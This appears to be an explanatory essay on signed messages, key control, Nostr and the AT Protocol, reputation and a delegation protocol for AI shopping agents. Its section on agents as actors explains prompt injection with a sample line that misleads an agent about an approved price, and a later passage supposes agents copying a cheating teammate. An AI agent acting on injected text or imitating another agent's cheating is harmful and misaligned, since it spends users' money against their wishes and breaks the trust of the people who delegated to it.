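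Keys are the weakest part of the design for ordinary users. If Ana loses her private key, nobody can reset it, so she has to start again with a new key and persuade her followers that it is hers. If a thief copies it, the thief can post as Ana indefinitely, and every app will accept the signatures. In 2024 Nostr's developers were still discussing how to let users replace a key. Brander's rule of "not your keys, not your data" doesn't account for lost or stolen keys, which may be a bigger risk than a bad platform owner for someone who has never backed up a password.

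### How the AT Protocol divides the work

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which is designed to combine portability with the convenience of a platform. Ana's posts and contacts are on a personal data server, which Bluesky or anyone else can run. Another server, confusingly also called a relay, gathers the posts from all the personal data servers into one stream. An app server then indexes the stream so Ben can search the whole network and see all the replies to a post.

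| Part | Nostr | AT Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A key pair that the user generates offline | A permanent identifier in a public directory, which points to the user's current keys and server |
| Data storage | Copies on whichever relays the user posts to | One personal data server, which the user can leave for another |
| Relay | Stores messages from users who choose it and passes them on | Collects posts from the whole network for apps to use |
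| Moderation | Each relay sets its own rules, and users choose relays | Users can add moderation services to Bluesky's own |

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 66.9 million identities in the directory. These are registrations, including abandoned accounts, so they are a poor measure of how many people use Bluesky. Nobody can make an equivalent count for Nostr, where a program can generate thousands of keys a minute without registering any of them.

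*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a social media research proposal, notes that Bluesky users can change data servers or apps and keep their identity and content. But Bluesky normally holds the signing keys of the users it hosts. This lets users recover their accounts by email if they forget their passwords, but it also means that most Bluesky users fail Brander's test. Users can register a separate recovery key and keep it at home, though few are likely to do so before they need it.

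Other parts also depend on the company. Direct messages run through a central Bluesky service, according to *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026), and Bluesky enforces its basic moderation across the network. Independent groups are working on alternatives. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a service for astronomers on the AT Protocol, names Blacksky and Eurosky as projects that would let users carry on if Bluesky turned against them.

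### Is Bluesky decentralized?

Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote the ActivityPub standard, argued in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (November 2024) that Bluesky was neither decentralized nor federated, though she thought credible exit was a worthwhile goal for it. Bryan Newbold, a Bluesky engineer, encouraged her to write the critique and then published a reply.

Lemmer-Webber and Newbold disagreed partly about the meaning of "decentralized." Lemmer-Webber calls a system decentralized only if it spreads power so that no node has special power at the center. Newbold used a looser definition from an internet standards document, RFC 9518, under which a network qualifies if it does not always rely completely on a single point. Lemmer-Webber traced that wording to a 1964 paper by the engineer Paul Baran and showed that he had applied it to a hierarchy of hubs, a design he was criticizing.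 Newbold conceded that "federation" was not the best term for Bluesky.

Her technical argument was about how traffic grows as more people run their own servers. If 26 users each run a server and send one message a day to one other person, a network that delivers messages only to their recipients carries 26 deliveries a day. If every server has to receive every message so that nobody misses a reply, the network carries $26 \times 26 = 676$. Five more users would add 5 daily deliveries in the first system and 285 in the second. In a network of a million users, they would add 5 and 10,000,025.

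The arithmetic is right for a network in which every user runs a full copy of the infrastructure, but Newbold said Bluesky was not aiming for that. It wanted the performance of a centralized service, and he accepted that some components might need an organization to run them. At the end of 2024, a relay that kept a full archive needed about 16 terabytes of fast storage. Newbold pointed to Wikipedia, Signal and the Internet Archive as evidence that nonprofits can run large services. Lemmer-Webber replied that such organizations have large budgets, and that users could leave Bluesky only if another organization of similar cost and complexity took its place.

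They agreed on much of the engineering but disagreed about whether it is enough for users to be able to switch between a few large providers, or whether ordinary people should also be able to run a full part of the network. Lemmer-Webber compared the first arrangement to a town whose only restaurants are Burger King and McDonald's. Brander is closer to Newbold on this, because he thinks large servers are unavoidable and asks only that they not be in charge. But he would also want users to hold the keys. Lemmer-Webber worried about control of the keys too, since a future owner of Bluesky might refuse to let users change their keys and leave.

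Brander wrote that relays are "what you would get in the end anyway". In a talk at a 2025 AT Protocol conference, the developer Ryan Barrett compared six protocols and credited Brander with the idea that protocols are converging. Barrett found a trend toward key pairs, relays, content hashes and domain names as handles. He said that a protocol combining them would look a lot like the AT Protocol, though Nostr had many of the same features. If the same trend can lead to either design, it is evidence for signed data that can move between servers, but not for Nostr in particular. Brander doesn't treat the AT Protocol and Nostr as exclusive choices, and his 2026 sketch of a protocol for AI agents borrows from both.

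## Signed messages as a basis for trust between people and AI agents

A year and a half before his essay on relays, Brander gave a different reason for people to hold their own keys. In *LLMs break the internet. Signing everything fixes it*, published in Squishy Computer in April 2023, he argued that language models had made it almost effortless to imitate people online but couldn't forge their signatures. In 2026 he extended the idea to AI agents that deal with one another on their users' behalf.

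### Cheap text and signatures

GPT-4 then cost \$0.06 per 1,000 tokens, which Brander calculated as about \$0.00008 a word. At that price, a scammer could generate a separate 200-word message for each of a million people for \$16,000. People judge strangers online by how they write and sound and by how many others seem to agree with them, and Brander expected software to fake all of these signals. But however well a model imitates Ana, it can't sign messages as her without her private key.

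The web already uses signatures to identify servers. The lock icon in Ben's browser shows that he has reached the real website, not that the person posting there as Ana is Ana. Websites leave that problem to central moderators, and Brander argued from Ashby's law that a central team could never match the variety of abuse that models would produce. He compared this to corporate networks, which used to trust every device inside the firewall. As more staff and applications needed a way through, the firewall protected less, and companies began checking each user instead.

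Signing doesn't quite answer Brander's original question of how to know "this is you, and not an AI". Ana can have a chatbot write her post and then sign it herself. Her signature shows only that whoever holds her key endorses the text, though for many purposes that is what Ben needs to know. Brander conceded later in his post that keys and reputations might not separate people from bots.

He also predicted a "tidal wave of spam, identity theft, phishing, ransomware" within 36 months, or by April 2026. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of \$10.3 billion in 2022 and \$16.6 billion in 2024, a rise of about 60%. Complaints rose only 7% over that period, and phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 to 193,000. Investment scams accounted for roughly half of the extra losses. By the end of 2024, fraud had worsened as he predicted, but the increase looks more like bigger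 thefts than a flood of messages, and the figures don't show how much of it came from AI. Signatures help when a criminal pretends to be someone's daughter, but they would have done little for many of these victims, because an investment scammer can sign messages with his own valid key.

### Webs of trust, reputation and attestations

Brander's way of deciding which keys to trust starts with people who know each other. For example, Ana and Ben might meet and exchange keys. If Ana then signs a statement that another key belongs to her friend Chloe, Ben can accept Chloe's key without meeting her, and he can be more confident in it if other friends also vouch for it. This is a web of trust, which Phil Zimmermann described in the 1994 manual for his encryption program PGP.

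Trust weakens as it passes through more people. If, for illustration, each person in a chain is right 90% of the time, a chain of three is right 73% of the time and a chain of ten only 35%. Brander thought friend-to-friend trust would start to fail beyond about 150 people. For larger groups he proposed reputation, a public record of what each key has done. Such records make Airbnb guests willing to sleep in strangers' houses, but Airbnb owns the records. Brander wanted them to be part of the open protocol and to work without real names. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, might let Ana show that she has a good record without disclosing who she is.

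Attestations are signed statements about a key, for example that its holder is human or sends spam. Anyone could publish them, and each user could choose whose to apply. Brander credited Bluesky with taking this approach to moderation.

The newsletter Weekly Thing praised the post but pointed out that webs of trust, which people had tried two decades earlier, never caught on because signing and trading keys was too hard. This is a serious objection to a system for people, but it may be weaker for AI agents, since software can handle the keys. However, Ana would then have to trust her agent's judgment about whom to vouch for.

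Cheap keys are a bigger problem. Brander argued that reputation turns dealings between strangers into a repeated game in which cheating stops paying. Say a seller makes a profit of $v$ on each honest deal, values each future deal at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before it, and could gain an extra $g$ by cheating once. If cheating ends the seller's business, honesty pays when

$$\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta} > g$$

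With $v = 5$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the future business is worth \$245, so a seller who gives it up to steal \$200 ends up worse off. But a seller who can throw away the key and build an equally good record under a new one for \$30 comes out \$170 ahead. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this problem in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001) and concluded that communities end up distrusting all newcomers, including the honest ones.

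A cheat can also create thousands of keys and use them to sign recommendations for each other. John Douceur showed in "The Sybil Attack" (2002) that a network can almost never rule this out without a central authority to vouch for identities. Webs of trust offer a partial defense. If Ben counts only recommendations that lead back to people he knows, the fake keys have no effect until the cheat fools a real friend into recommending one. But this works only for sellers his friends have some connection to. For everyone else he needs a barrier to entry, such as a deposit or an identity check, and whoever runs the check becomes a gatekeeper.

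### Where cryptography moves trust

Squishy Computer's *Cryptography scales trust* (February 2025) placed signatures within a larger theory of trust. When Ana visits her bank's website, the data passes through computers whose owners she has never heard of, but she has to trust only the bank's key, which protects the data. Brander stressed that this moves trust to a part of the system that can grow, rather than eliminating it. He quoted the security engineer Lea Kissner, who described cryptography as a tool for turning many different problems into key management problems.

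Brander then drew on the researcher David Ronfeldt's list of four ways to organize a society: tribes, institutions, markets and networks. In his account, language made large tribes possible, writing made institutions possible and money made markets possible. He suggested that cryptographic protocols might do the same for networks, by linking small groups whose members trust each other in a society where trust is declining. He ended by asking readers who was building such networks, preferably ones that supplied needs like food and water. The conjecture is interesting, but he didn't have a working example.

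Brander's claim that everyone on such a network can cooperate "even if they don't trust each-other" goes too far. Cryptography can stop anyone between Ana and a shop from altering her order, but the shop can still send her a broken lamp. A smart contract, a program that pays out automatically when a condition is met, still relies on someone to report whether the lamp works. He had said himself that people must trust the endpoints, which are the hardest part of the system to trust when they are AI agents.

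### Why an agent resembles an actor

Squishy Computer's *Agents are actors* (April 2026) starts from the actor model, a way of building software from units that keep their state private and interact only by sending messages. An actor receives a message, updates its state, may create more actors, and sends messages in response. An AI agent does much the same. It receives a request, adds it to its context (the text the model works from), may start sub-agents, and replies. Brander took four ground rules from the model:

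- Agents never share state, so one can learn about another only through messages.
- Each agent handles the messages in its inbox one at a time.
- Agents send messages without stopping to wait for the reply.
- Sending a message looks the same whether the recipient is on the same computer or a distant one.

Brander uses the last rule to get from a programming technique to an open network. If Ana's agent can delegate work to a helper on her laptop, it can contact a shop's agent in the same way.

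Actor programmers also have standard ways of organizing work. If Ana wants a desk lamp, her agent can ask ten shops' agents for prices at once and compare the answers, a pattern called scatter-gather. Brander noted that Claude Code already uses this pattern to explore code. Ana's agent can then create a sub-agent that handles only the purchase and ends after reporting back. If the sub-agent crashes, Ana's agent can act as its supervisor and either restart it or refer the problem upward.

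Downes (2026) liked the proposal because it might let developers combine many small parts into large systems, which object-oriented programming had failed to do. Brander traced that ambition to Alan Kay, who designed an early form of object-oriented programming and compared objects to biological cells. In a talk Brander quoted, Kay imagined each cell spending about 90% of its energy protecting itself from the outside world.

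The comparison is weakest here, because language models are poorly protected against manipulation by the messages they receive. In ordinary actor software, a programmer decides in advance what each kind of message can do. A model reads a stranger's message as text alongside Ana's instructions, so a line such as "the buyer has approved a higher price" may change what it does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Keeping state private stops other agents from editing the memory of Ana's agent, but it doesn't stop them from manipulating the agent through messages.

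### The protocol and a \$200 budget

Brander describes his protocol in one paragraph. Each agent signs a message in the JSON text format with a key the agent controls, and sends it over HTTP, the protocol browsers use. He would borrow the method of signing from Nostr, replaceable keys from the AT Protocol, and delegation from UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), a format that engineers at Fission developed. In UCAN, a permission is a signed note that names the recipient's key. The recipient can pass on all or part of the permission by signing another note, but can't add to it.

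In an example that isn't Brander's, Ana lets her agent spend up to \$200 on her home office, and the agent assigns a sub-agent to buy a lamp.

| Who signs | Who receives it | What it allows or requests | Limit or price | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her agent | Buying things for her home office | \$200 | Friday |
| Her agent | The sub-agent | Buying one desk lamp | \$80 | Tonight |
| The sub-agent | The seller's agent | One desk lamp | \$65 | Tonight |

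The sub-agent sends the order along with both permissions. The seller's agent then

1. checks that the key named in the agent's note signed the order,
2. checks that the key named in Ana's note signed the agent's note,
3. checks Ana's own signature,
4. confirms that neither permission has expired and that $65 \le 80 \le 200$.

The seller's agent would refuse if the sub-agent ordered a \$95 lamp, or if Ana's agent had tried to pass on \$300. Neither check requires contacting Ana or a platform, and the sub-agent never needs her password.

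However, the signatures don't enforce the total budget. Ana's agent could give \$80 each to three sub-agents, and every purchase would pass the checks even if the total came to \$240, because no seller sees what the others have sold. Somebody has to keep a running total, most likely Ana's bank or a payment company, and that company can then refuse her purchases. Canceling a permission early is similarly difficult, because the seller has to find out in time.

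In January 2026, Robin Sloan, a novelist who has designed his own protocol, quoted a related question from the writer Tina He in *New protocols for AI* (Sloan, 2026). She asked what could serve as cryptographic proof that an agent's request represents a human's will. The chain of permissions partly answers this. It proves that Ana's key authorized a lamp for up to \$80, but not that Ana would have wanted this particular lamp.

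If Ana can replace her key, sellers need a place to look up her current one. Most AT Protocol users rely on a directory called did:plc. Bluesky built and ran it, and in September 2025 the company announced plans to transfer it to an independent association in Switzerland. The directory's operator can't give Ana's identity to somebody else, because a change needs a signature from a key she has already authorized (or that her host holds for her). But the operator could refuse to record her new key, or the directory could go offline. Nostr has no such directory. Brander proposed borrowing from both protocols but didn't say who should run the lookup.

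His simplest version gives each agent a web address. This makes sense for private messages between two agents, which don't need relays. But the company that hosts the address can cut the agent off, and an agent on a sleeping laptop can't answer. Ana would keep her key and could move to another host if other agents had a way to find the new address.

### What a good record is worth

Brander wrote that signed messages would let agents build "cryptographically-verifiable reputations" and choose partners based on them. The signatures would make it hard to forge an agent's history or deny having sent a message, but they wouldn't show whether the agent had been honest. If a shop's product page tricked the sub-agent into buying a useless \$80 lamp, every signature in the chain would still be valid.

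In that case Ana's limit protects her better than anyone's reputation would, because she can't lose more than \$80 on that purchase however badly the sub-agent was fooled. Delegation therefore seems the strongest part of the sketch, since it works without anyone having to predict how an agent will behave.

A reputation is useful only if it helps predict how an agent will behave, but an agent can keep the same key after the model behind it changes. An agent might complete 1,000 honest sales using one model, then switch overnight to another. Its key and record would stay the same, but the new model might fall for tricks that the old one resisted. Sellers could name the model in each signed message, but buyers would have to take their word for it unless the company running the model also signed.

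Other agents can also change how an agent behaves. Their messages go into the text its model works from, so an agent that was honest while working alone might copy a teammate that cheated and got away with it. Buyers could not foresee that from a clean record of solo work.

Brander's rule against shared state might slow the spread of cheating by hiding most of it from other agents. Signed messages could also help investigators trace where the cheating began, a more modest use than predicting who will be honest.

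The agent's key is stored in a file or a secure chip on some computer. Brander called the key "agent-controlled", but if Ana's agent runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can probably use it, and by Brander's own principle that gives OpenAI control. Ana can limit the damage by keeping her main key at home and issuing permissions that expire quickly.

### When a shop refuses the agent

One side may not want to deal with agents, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) said that it had detected Comet's agent in its store that August, that Perplexity had disguised it as the Chrome browser, and that all agents in the store had to act transparently. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label to its traffic that would have let Amazon identify and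 block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking.

The courts disagreed about how much the customer's permission counts. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorization even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reported. On 10 September it left the ruling in place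 despite another request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) described the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship.

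Brander's protocol would meet some of Amazon's stated objections. A signed message identifies the agent, and a limited permission could replace a stored password. But the protocol would also give Amazon a reliable way to recognize agents and block them. Perplexity's assistant was hard to block partly because it looked like an ordinary browser. Signing therefore helps Ana most with shops that already want her agent's business. If a shop refuses her agent, her signed permission might support an argument in court that she was the one shopping. But the August ruling was about hacking laws and did not require Amazon to serve agents. Getting Amazon to serve them would take a new law or enough lost sales to change its mind.

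### Who runs the agent protocols and the models

Developers already have open protocols for agents. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. Both companies later gave up sole control of their protocols. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund there, which it had founded with OpenAI and Block.

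| | MCP | A2A | Brander's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Connecting a model to tools and data | Messages between agents | Messages between agents |
| Origin | Anthropic | Google | One newsletter post |
| Governance | A fund at the Linux Foundation | A project at the Linux Foundation | None proposed |
| Usual proof of permission | A token from the service's login system | Whatever login method the service chooses | A chain of signatures that starts with the user's key |

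The arrangement resembles the consortia that Brander praised as a way to spread power, and anyone may implement either protocol without asking. But the service usually decides who gets access and can withdraw it. Brander's chain differs in that it begins with Ana, though the seller still decides whether to honor it. Developers could also add signed permissions to A2A messages, which would fit Brander's advice against forking ecosystems better than starting a rival protocol would.

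None of these protocols gives users control of the models. Brander's own Busytown coordinates copies of Claude Code, so Anthropic can raise the price, change how the agents behave or stop supplying them. A common message format would make it easier to switch to another company's agents, and Ana could keep her keys, permissions and records when she did. She could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer she controls, if she accepted weaker performance than that of the best commercial models.

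Sloan thought the AI industry was far more centralized than the computer industry had been when the internet began, and that this was a bad sign for interesting protocols. He expected the industry to change and hoped that good, odd protocols might help change it. So far the industry has mostly shaped the protocols instead, since Anthropic and Google wrote the ones that agents now use.
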